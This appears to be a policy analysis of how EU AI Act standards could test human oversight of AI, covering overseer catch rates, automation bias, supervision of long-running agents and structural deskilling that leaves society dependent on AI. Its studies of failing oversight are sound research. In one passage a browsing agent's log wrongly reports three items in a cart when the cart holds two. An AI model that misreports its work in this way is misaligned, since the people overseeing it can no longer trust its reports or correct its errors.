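The most obvious objection is that testing is expensive. Tests need people trained in experimental methods, and a provider might have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. They also need many cases. If overseers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between roughly 30 and 50 per cent, so the result doesn't establish whether they exceed the break-even point of 38 per cent. Measuring a 2 per cent rate of wrongful overrides to within one percentage point takes about 750 more cases,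 all ones the system got right. At three minutes each, the 850 cases would take more than 40 hours of overseers' time, not counting the time needed to design the test and analyse the results.

A large provider can spread the cost of testing over hundreds of customers, and it need not repeat the test for each one if it recruits typical users and gives them a typical workload. For a start-up, the cost is a real burden. But vague rules also burden small firms, as *How to Test for Compliance* acknowledges, because a firm without a compliance department cannot tell whether it has done enough. Without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could always tell an auditor afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible. Laux and Ruschemeier add that standardised tests for automation bias could lower the cost of testing, if psychologists develop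 them.

The objection from context is harder to answer. Monitoring a self-driving car takes hours of sustained attention, while judging a loan application may take training in ethics, so a result from one is weak evidence about the other. Results can also change over time in the same workplace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool. But they gradually returned to their old habits, so a test in the first month would have been a poor guide to their decisions in the third year.

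*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change. It argues that the questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" can be answered only for a particular use. It proposes a general standard to define terms and principles, sector standards to identify the relevant risks, and a regularly updated repository of tests and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods for the repository.

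This would suit oversight well. The general standard could define a catch rate and a wrongful-override rate, a recruitment standard could list the errors that matter in hiring, and the repository could hold sets of applications with known mistakes. Employers could also train overseers on these sets, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends practice on cases known to be wrong. However, JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general layer.

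The testers may not agree on what counts as an error when they test for discrimination. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers selection fair if every group's success rate is at least 80 per cent of the best group's. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. Yet the employer may judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. Monitoring real outcomes does not resolve the disagreement either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which works through a similar hiring tool, lists the later job performance of the people hired as one outcome, but this cannot be measured for the applicant ranked 180th, who is never hired.

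Testers can avoid part of the problem by planting errors that nobody disputes, such as a score that ignores a qualification stated in the application. This measures whether the recruiter is paying attention, but no laboratory test will measure whether the recruiter's idea of fairness is a good one.

### The Commission's criteria

The European Commission will judge the finished standard against a checklist. The checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests that let others verify compliance objectively.

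A stop button meets both criteria easily. The standard can require the system to halt within two seconds of the command, and two laboratories timing it will get the same answer. An overseer's performance varies much more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 8 per cent of the silent defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. A provider who could choose either the test material or the overseers could produce almost any result.

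The criteria therefore push drafters towards buttons, records and training certificates, which are clear and reproducible but are weak evidence of whether errors get caught. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect much the same of the accuracy standard, but Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Article 14 contains no similar provision for oversight.

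A test of human overseers can be reproducible if the standard describes the procedure closely enough. It would have to fix the overseers' qualifications, the number of cases, the share of planted errors, the time per case and the scoring. Two laboratories would then get results that agree within a known margin, as they do in trials of medicines. People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do in ordinary work, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to an average. An upper limit would still be informative if it were low, for example if overseers caught only 30 per cent of the planted errors.

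The criteria do not rule out such a test, but two others make it harder to write: a standard should not interpret the law, and its requirements should concern the product. Drafters could partly meet these by specifying a test of the interface with a defined group of users and requiring the provider to publish the result, without saying what score is sufficient. A buyer could then compare two ranking tools by how many planted errors recruiters caught with each. The material on automation-bias tests in prEN 18229-3 is too short to contain such a procedure.

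### When the system works for hours

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that most ideas about oversight assume a system that gives one output to a person who accepts or rejects it. An agent may search, write, send and delete for hours before anyone looks. If each run takes 200 steps and each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong, about 63 per cent of runs will contain at least one error. An overseer who reads every tenth step and recognises 40 per cent of the errors there will find 4 per cent of all errors. Later steps may also build on an early mistake, so the final result can look consistent and still be wrong.

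Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people supervising a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent errands such as ordering a pizza or comparing ticket prices. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. A standards body that relies on logs for later review has to consider that an agent's own account of its work may be false.

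The researchers then built a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Another 12 people judged finished tasks with the old and the new display. With the new one, they recognised errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but on a checklist the new display would have counted as a clear improvement in oversight.

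The amount of checking an agent needs is also hard to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the other in 29.6 per cent. A clause that set the level of review by accuracy would have treated them alike. Many companies have so far let their agents run only briefly without human intervention. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in the same paper, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

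Research on human oversight is of limited help to drafters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of it is either conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little about what overseers do in their jobs. The experiments described here are mostly controlled studies of that kind.

For agents, the most promising clauses may be those that limit what the system can do without permission. The agent in the web-browsing study had to ask before any action it could not undo. Engineers can test such a rule with ordinary methods, and the overseer can attend to a few important moments instead of hours of activity. The rule still depends on the overseer, and some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described approving commands without examining them. An inspector could confirm in an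 afternoon that a recruitment agent sends no rejection letter until a recruiter approves it, but would need a test with recruiters to find out whether they read any of the 380 applications before clicking.

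## Whether standards can address effects on institutions and society

Suppose the recruiters in the test read a fair sample of the 380 low-ranked applications before clicking, and correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a thousand employers get the same result, each with a tool that meets the standard and a trained overseer. Ten years later, hardly any of them could fill a post without the tool, even though they all followed the rules.

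This concern is structural because the harm comes from all the employers together. Standards bodies write rules for individual systems or organisations, and here no individual system or organisation has failed.

### A thousand compliant employers

Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. At the start, 1,000 employers each have five recruiters who can judge applications unaided. Every year one in ten of these recruiters leaves the profession, and the employers replace them with people who have only learned to supervise the tool. After ten years, about 1,740 of the original 5,000 remain.

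An employer that assesses only its own position may find little to worry about, because it can hire five of the 1,740 experienced recruiters if the tool fails. But the other employers have the same plan. If 400 of them use the same supplier and its service stops, they will need 2,000 recruiters at once, which is 260 more than there are.

A shared hiring algorithm may harm applicants even if it doesn't malfunction. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled employers that choose between a shared algorithm and their own judgement. They proved that the overall quality of hiring can fall when every employer adopts the algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one employer alone. Employers who judge independently make different mistakes, so a good applicant rejected by one may be hired by another. With a shared algorithm, an applicant who ranks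 low for one post may rank low everywhere.

There is some direct evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found a potentially precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patients may explain part of the fall.

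Losing a skill is often harmless. Few firms could still calculate their payroll by hand, but anyone can check the sums with another program. A ranking of job applicants is harder to check, because the people best able to recognise a bad ranking are recruiters who can assess applicants themselves.

### Harm without a failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most general version of this argument. It says that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people entirely without harming themselves. If AI replaces that work, the systems no longer depend on people, and people also become less able to steer them because strikers and consumers lose bargaining power.

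Society can drift away from what people want without anyone intending it, even when every AI system does exactly what its specification requires. A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to a competitor that gives AI more authority. Firms and individuals also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects tools to do the recruiting has little reason to learn how to recruit, and the shortage of recruiters then makes the tools more necessary.

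A standard for checking whether a system meets its specification would therefore miss the problem. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among the possible remedies, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more from evading a rule when following it means giving up more value.

They extend the argument to an irreversible loss of human influence and possibly extinction. The hiring case depends only on the argument's first steps, which are easier to accept. Even these steps rest mostly on reasoning about incentives, with little measurement to support them.

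Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out people's ability to organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that corrects it, and the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and differences between countries, so trends may branch or reverse. Recruiters could strike, or some employers could advertise that a person reads every application.

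Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence the state and public opinion. Jedlička's criticism is still fair, since opposition to new technology has often changed how people use it, although people can only resist changes they notice.

The opinion article *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (Šucha, 2026) describes how an institution could lose skills and judgement without noticing. AI makes staff more productive, so managers cut posts, beginning with the junior ones in which people learn the work. The institution still produces its reports or rulings on time, and it measures little about itself other than output. By the time the AI makes a serious mistake, too few people remain who could recognise it.

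Šucha offers a plausible mechanism, and it implies that Jedlička's resistance would need measurements of recruiters' unaided performance. A union that knew this performance had fallen by a fifth could bargain over the decline, but without measurements it could only say that it was worried.

### Why standards have trouble with structural harm

The AI Act assesses systems one at a time. Šucha compares this to testing each source of a pollutant in isolation when the damage depends on the total. European air-quality law deals with this problem by limiting the concentration of pollutants in the air as well as the emissions from each source. The Act sets no comparable limit on how much of a profession's work may depend on AI.

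Engineers know that an AI product's effects extend beyond the product itself. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of software that predicts when equipment will fail. The prediction has little direct effect; the risk comes from how operators read it, how false alarms affect their trust and how maintenance routines change over time. But these changes happen at the customer's site, often years after the provider has tested the product.

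The European Commission's request also narrows what the drafters may cover. The Commission wants standards to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that "arise from the design and development" of high-risk systems in view of their intended purpose. The European Ombudsman described the task more broadly, as deciding how such systems should be "designed and used". If a ranking tool works well but recruiters forget how to assess candidates themselves, the harm comes mainly from use.

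The limit is not absolute. The same request lists democracy and the rule of law among the interests that the standards should help to protect. A drafter could also argue that a tool has a design flaw if it never requires a recruiter to form an independent opinion. This argument would cover the screen the recruiter uses, but it would be hard to extend to how many recruiters an employer trains.

The Act's term for large-scale harm, "systemic risk", is of little help because it refers to general-purpose models and so does not cover a specialised hiring tool. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) also criticises the definition for requiring a significant impact on the EU market, on the grounds that AI also changes social relations and political processes in ways that may hardly affect markets.

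Consensus would also be hard to reach, because employers, recruiters and suppliers would have to agree on how much spare human capacity is worth paying for, a question with no technical answer. European bodies have avoided easier questions. Davis and Schmidt examined two documents on data quality and bias that JTC 21 had already approved, and found that neither directly addresses what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. If a committee cannot agree on what counts as a biased tool, it is unlikely to agree on how many people should be able to work without one.

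*Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI safety, counts the loss of mental skills and disruption of the labour market among the gravest threats from AI, but places them outside its scope because engineers cannot solve them by improving the technology alone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI Act, arguing that product-safety standards concentrate on technical measures and will never be enough by themselves, even if companies had no undue influence on them.

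### The product-only criterion and two test clauses

The European Commission's checklist also calls for requirements on the product, not on an economic operator's "competence or resources". In EU product law, an economic operator is a company that makes, imports or sells a product. An employer that uses a hiring tool is even further outside the normal scope of such a standard.

The criterion makes sense for ordinary goods. An inspector can test a toy from a shop without asking how many people the manufacturer employs, and a small firm can comply as well as a large one if its toy is safe. But whether a thousand employers can still hire without a tool depends almost entirely on competence and resources.

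Two invented clauses show where the line falls.

| | "Keep enough trained staff to work 30 days without the system" | "The system shall offer a mode in which staff do the task unaided and results are recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | The employer's staff | A function of the product |
| Would two inspectors reach the same answer? | Doubtful, because "enough" depends on the workload | Probably: they check that the mode hides all scores and saves every decision |
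| Connection to Article 14 | Weak | Plausible, through the power not to use the system and awareness of automation bias |
| Effect on an employer with no experienced recruiters left | The employer breaks the rule | None |

The staffing clause fails the criterion, because it sets a rule for the employer's workforce and Article 14 regulates the system.

The clause on an unaided mode may pass. In this mode, the recruiter would see the applications in random order, without scores, and choose 20 for interview. The tool would store the recruiter's choices and could later compare them with its own ranking. Engineers can build this in a few weeks, and an inspector can test it in an hour.

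JTC 21 could include the clause even if the Commission doubted its connection to Article 14. The request requires drafters to separate the clauses a provider needs for compliance with the Act from those it does not. JTC 21 could put the unaided mode in the second group. Providers would then gain no legal advantage from following it, and many would leave it out.

A larger gap is that the clause gives employers a way to keep their recruiters in practice but does not require them to use it. The drafters could require the instructions for use to state how often staff should work unaided, for example on one vacancy in twenty. Employers would then have to comply, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. But the provider writes the instructions and earns its money from use of the tool, so it has an incentive to set a much lower frequency, such as one vacancy in a thousand.

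An employer that used the mode every week would still learn only about its own recruiters. It would not find out that 999 other employers had stopped training theirs, or that they all relied on the same supplier, because the records would stay on a thousand separate computers and no one would combine them.

### Standards for whole organisations

Other standards bodies publish documents that are not limited to products, and these are the best argument that standards can address wider effects. Four of these documents are relevant to the thousand employers.

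ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, comes closest to addressing these effects (ISO/IEC, 2025). It guides organisations that develop, provide or use AI in assessing how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals and societies. The final draft's contents list includes benefits as well as harms, people affected directly, other interested parties, and later monitoring and review. An employer that followed the standard could record that junior recruiters were losing practice and decide to rotate them through work without AI.

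However, each assessment covers a single system, and the title of the draft's template has a space for that system's name. An employer could correctly write that its tool has a very small effect on the recruiting profession. If a thousand employers wrote the same thing, all of their assessments could be correct, but none would estimate the tools' combined effect.

ISO/IEC 38507 is written for the people at the top of an organisation, such as a company's board. SC 42 and a committee on IT governance prepared it jointly (ISO/IEC, 2022). It covers accountability, the governance of decision-making, culture and values, and how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. A board could use it to ask which decisions the company must always be able to make without AI. Šucha similarly proposes that institutions decide deliberately which tasks to give to AI and which judgements to keep for people.

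But ISO/IEC 38507 covers what AI means for the organisation itself and refers readers to other standards for social responsibility. A board may reasonably decide that its company can do without human recruiters, and nothing in the document would lead it to consider what happens if every other board does the same.

IEEE 7000, the standard on values in design, applies earlier, while engineers are still planning the product. If recruiters told the design team that they wanted to keep their professional judgement, the team might add an unaided mode even if no law required it. But the team can only consult people it thinks of, and it is unlikely to think of people who would have become recruiters in 2035.

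ISO 26000, a 2010 guide to social responsibility, has the widest scope. It covers labour practices, including training at work, and an organisation's contribution to jobs and skills in its community. Representatives of governments, industry, workers, consumers and non-governmental organisations helped write it, which shows that a standards body can reach agreement on contested social questions. But reaching agreement meant leaving out requirements, and ISO states that the guide is not intended for certification. A company may claim to have considered the guide, but an auditor cannot find the company in violation of it.

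In the hiring case, these documents could prompt some employers to think about skills before they lose them. This is useful, especially in a hospital or ministry whose managers already want to do the right thing. The documents help much less where keeping skills costs money and competitors don't spend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to be the main cause of the problem.

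### What ISO 14001 achieved

Researchers have studied ISO 14001, an environmental management standard first published in 1996, for long enough to show what such standards can do. It requires an organisation to set its own environmental objectives, commit to obeying the law and keep improving its management, but it does not limit emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly lets an organisation choose and justify its own controls on AI.

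The results are mixed, but some studies have found benefits. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,700 facilities in the United States and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, complied better with clean-air law. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that firms with good records were more likely to seek certification. Their companion article that year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified facilities also reduced their toxic emissions more than others did.

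Barla (2007), however, followed 37 plants in *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry* and found that certification did not reduce suspended solids in their wastewater. Aravind and Christmann (2011) suggest one explanation in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*. They found that certified facilities differed in how seriously they applied the standard in daily work, and that those that applied it well had better environmental results.

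Evidence on people's working lives is scarcer. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. Employment and earnings grew faster at the companies that adopted it. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

A management standard can therefore change behaviour modestly, on average, which is evidence that such standards are more than paperwork. But the comparison with AI has limits. The American facilities had to obey clean-air law with or without a certificate, so the standard helped them meet an existing duty, whereas no law requires an employer to preserve its recruiters' skills.

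Potoski and Prakash could also measure emissions because a 1986 law requires many American facilities to report their toxic releases to the government. Without those reports, they could only have counted certificates. No similar register exists for the skills of recruiters, doctors or civil servants.

### What only law, bargaining and public monitoring can add

Lawmakers can impose the staffing clause that a product standard cannot contain, and they can examine a whole industry. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires firms to plan how they would stop using a supplier of critical technology. It also lets European supervisors designate suppliers on which too much of the financial system depends. A similar rule for recruitment could let regulators identify the one supplier behind the 400 employers, which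 no employer could do alone. Such a rule would be burdensome for hiring and is easier to justify for hospitals or courts.

Trade unions can set staffing rules too. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television studios set minimum numbers of writers for many series and barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. Because the agreement covered the main studios together, none could gain an advantage by cutting its writing staff. In Germany, works councils have a say in training when an employer changes the work so much that employees' skills are no longer enough. The AI Act allows member states to keep or encourage agreements that protect workers better.

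Bargaining works best where unions are strong, and it protects people who already have jobs. Job applicants have no say in it, and a union of recruiters might defend jobs that are no longer needed.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, warns that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI. It recommends continuous monitoring, independent evaluations and reporting of incidents and near misses. It also calls for stronger testing and human oversight for uses that would be difficult to reverse, and for more European capacity to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that make it.

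This supports public monitoring, but incident reports would not reveal the problem in the hiring case, because a thousand employers gradually losing a skill produce no incident until the tool fails. The demand for special care with hard-to-reverse uses is more helpful because it gives authorities a reason to ask, before a ministry automates a task, how long it would take to train people to do it again.

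### Shared measurements

Standards bodies could help these institutions by defining what to measure. Šucha proposes a "dependency index" based on regular tests of what staff can do without AI, compared with what they do with it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Both measures need definitions before anyone can use them to compare employers. For example, if a recruiter approves the tool's top 20 without reading further, someone has to decide whether that counts as the recruiter's decision or the tool's.

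The unaided mode could supply the data. Suppose each employer gives its recruiters 20 test applications a year with agreed answers, and they get 60 per cent right. The margin of error for a single employer is about 21 percentage points, too wide to detect a fall to 55 per cent. If a public body pools the results of all thousand employers, the 20,000 answers reduce the margin to less than one point. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because colleagues tend to make similar mistakes, but a five-point fall would still be detectable.

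A standard for this would have to specify what counts as working unaided, how to choose the staff, how to score the answers and how to store the results. Technical committees handle such questions well. The committee would not have to decide how much skill is enough, because a parliament or the two sides in a wage negotiation could do that once they had the figures.

The method could still fail if an employer selected its best recruiters for the test or refused to hand over results that made it look careless. Only a law could require random selection and reporting. The figures could also be misleading if unaided performance fell because applications had changed, so the body that collects them would need to repeat some old test cases every year.

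The Commission may soon have a chance to ask for such a standard. Its request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, probably before the oversight standard is finished, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it. It could then ask, in one added sentence, for a common method of recording unaided work. An authority would still have to collect the results, because JTC 21 cannot make employers report anything.
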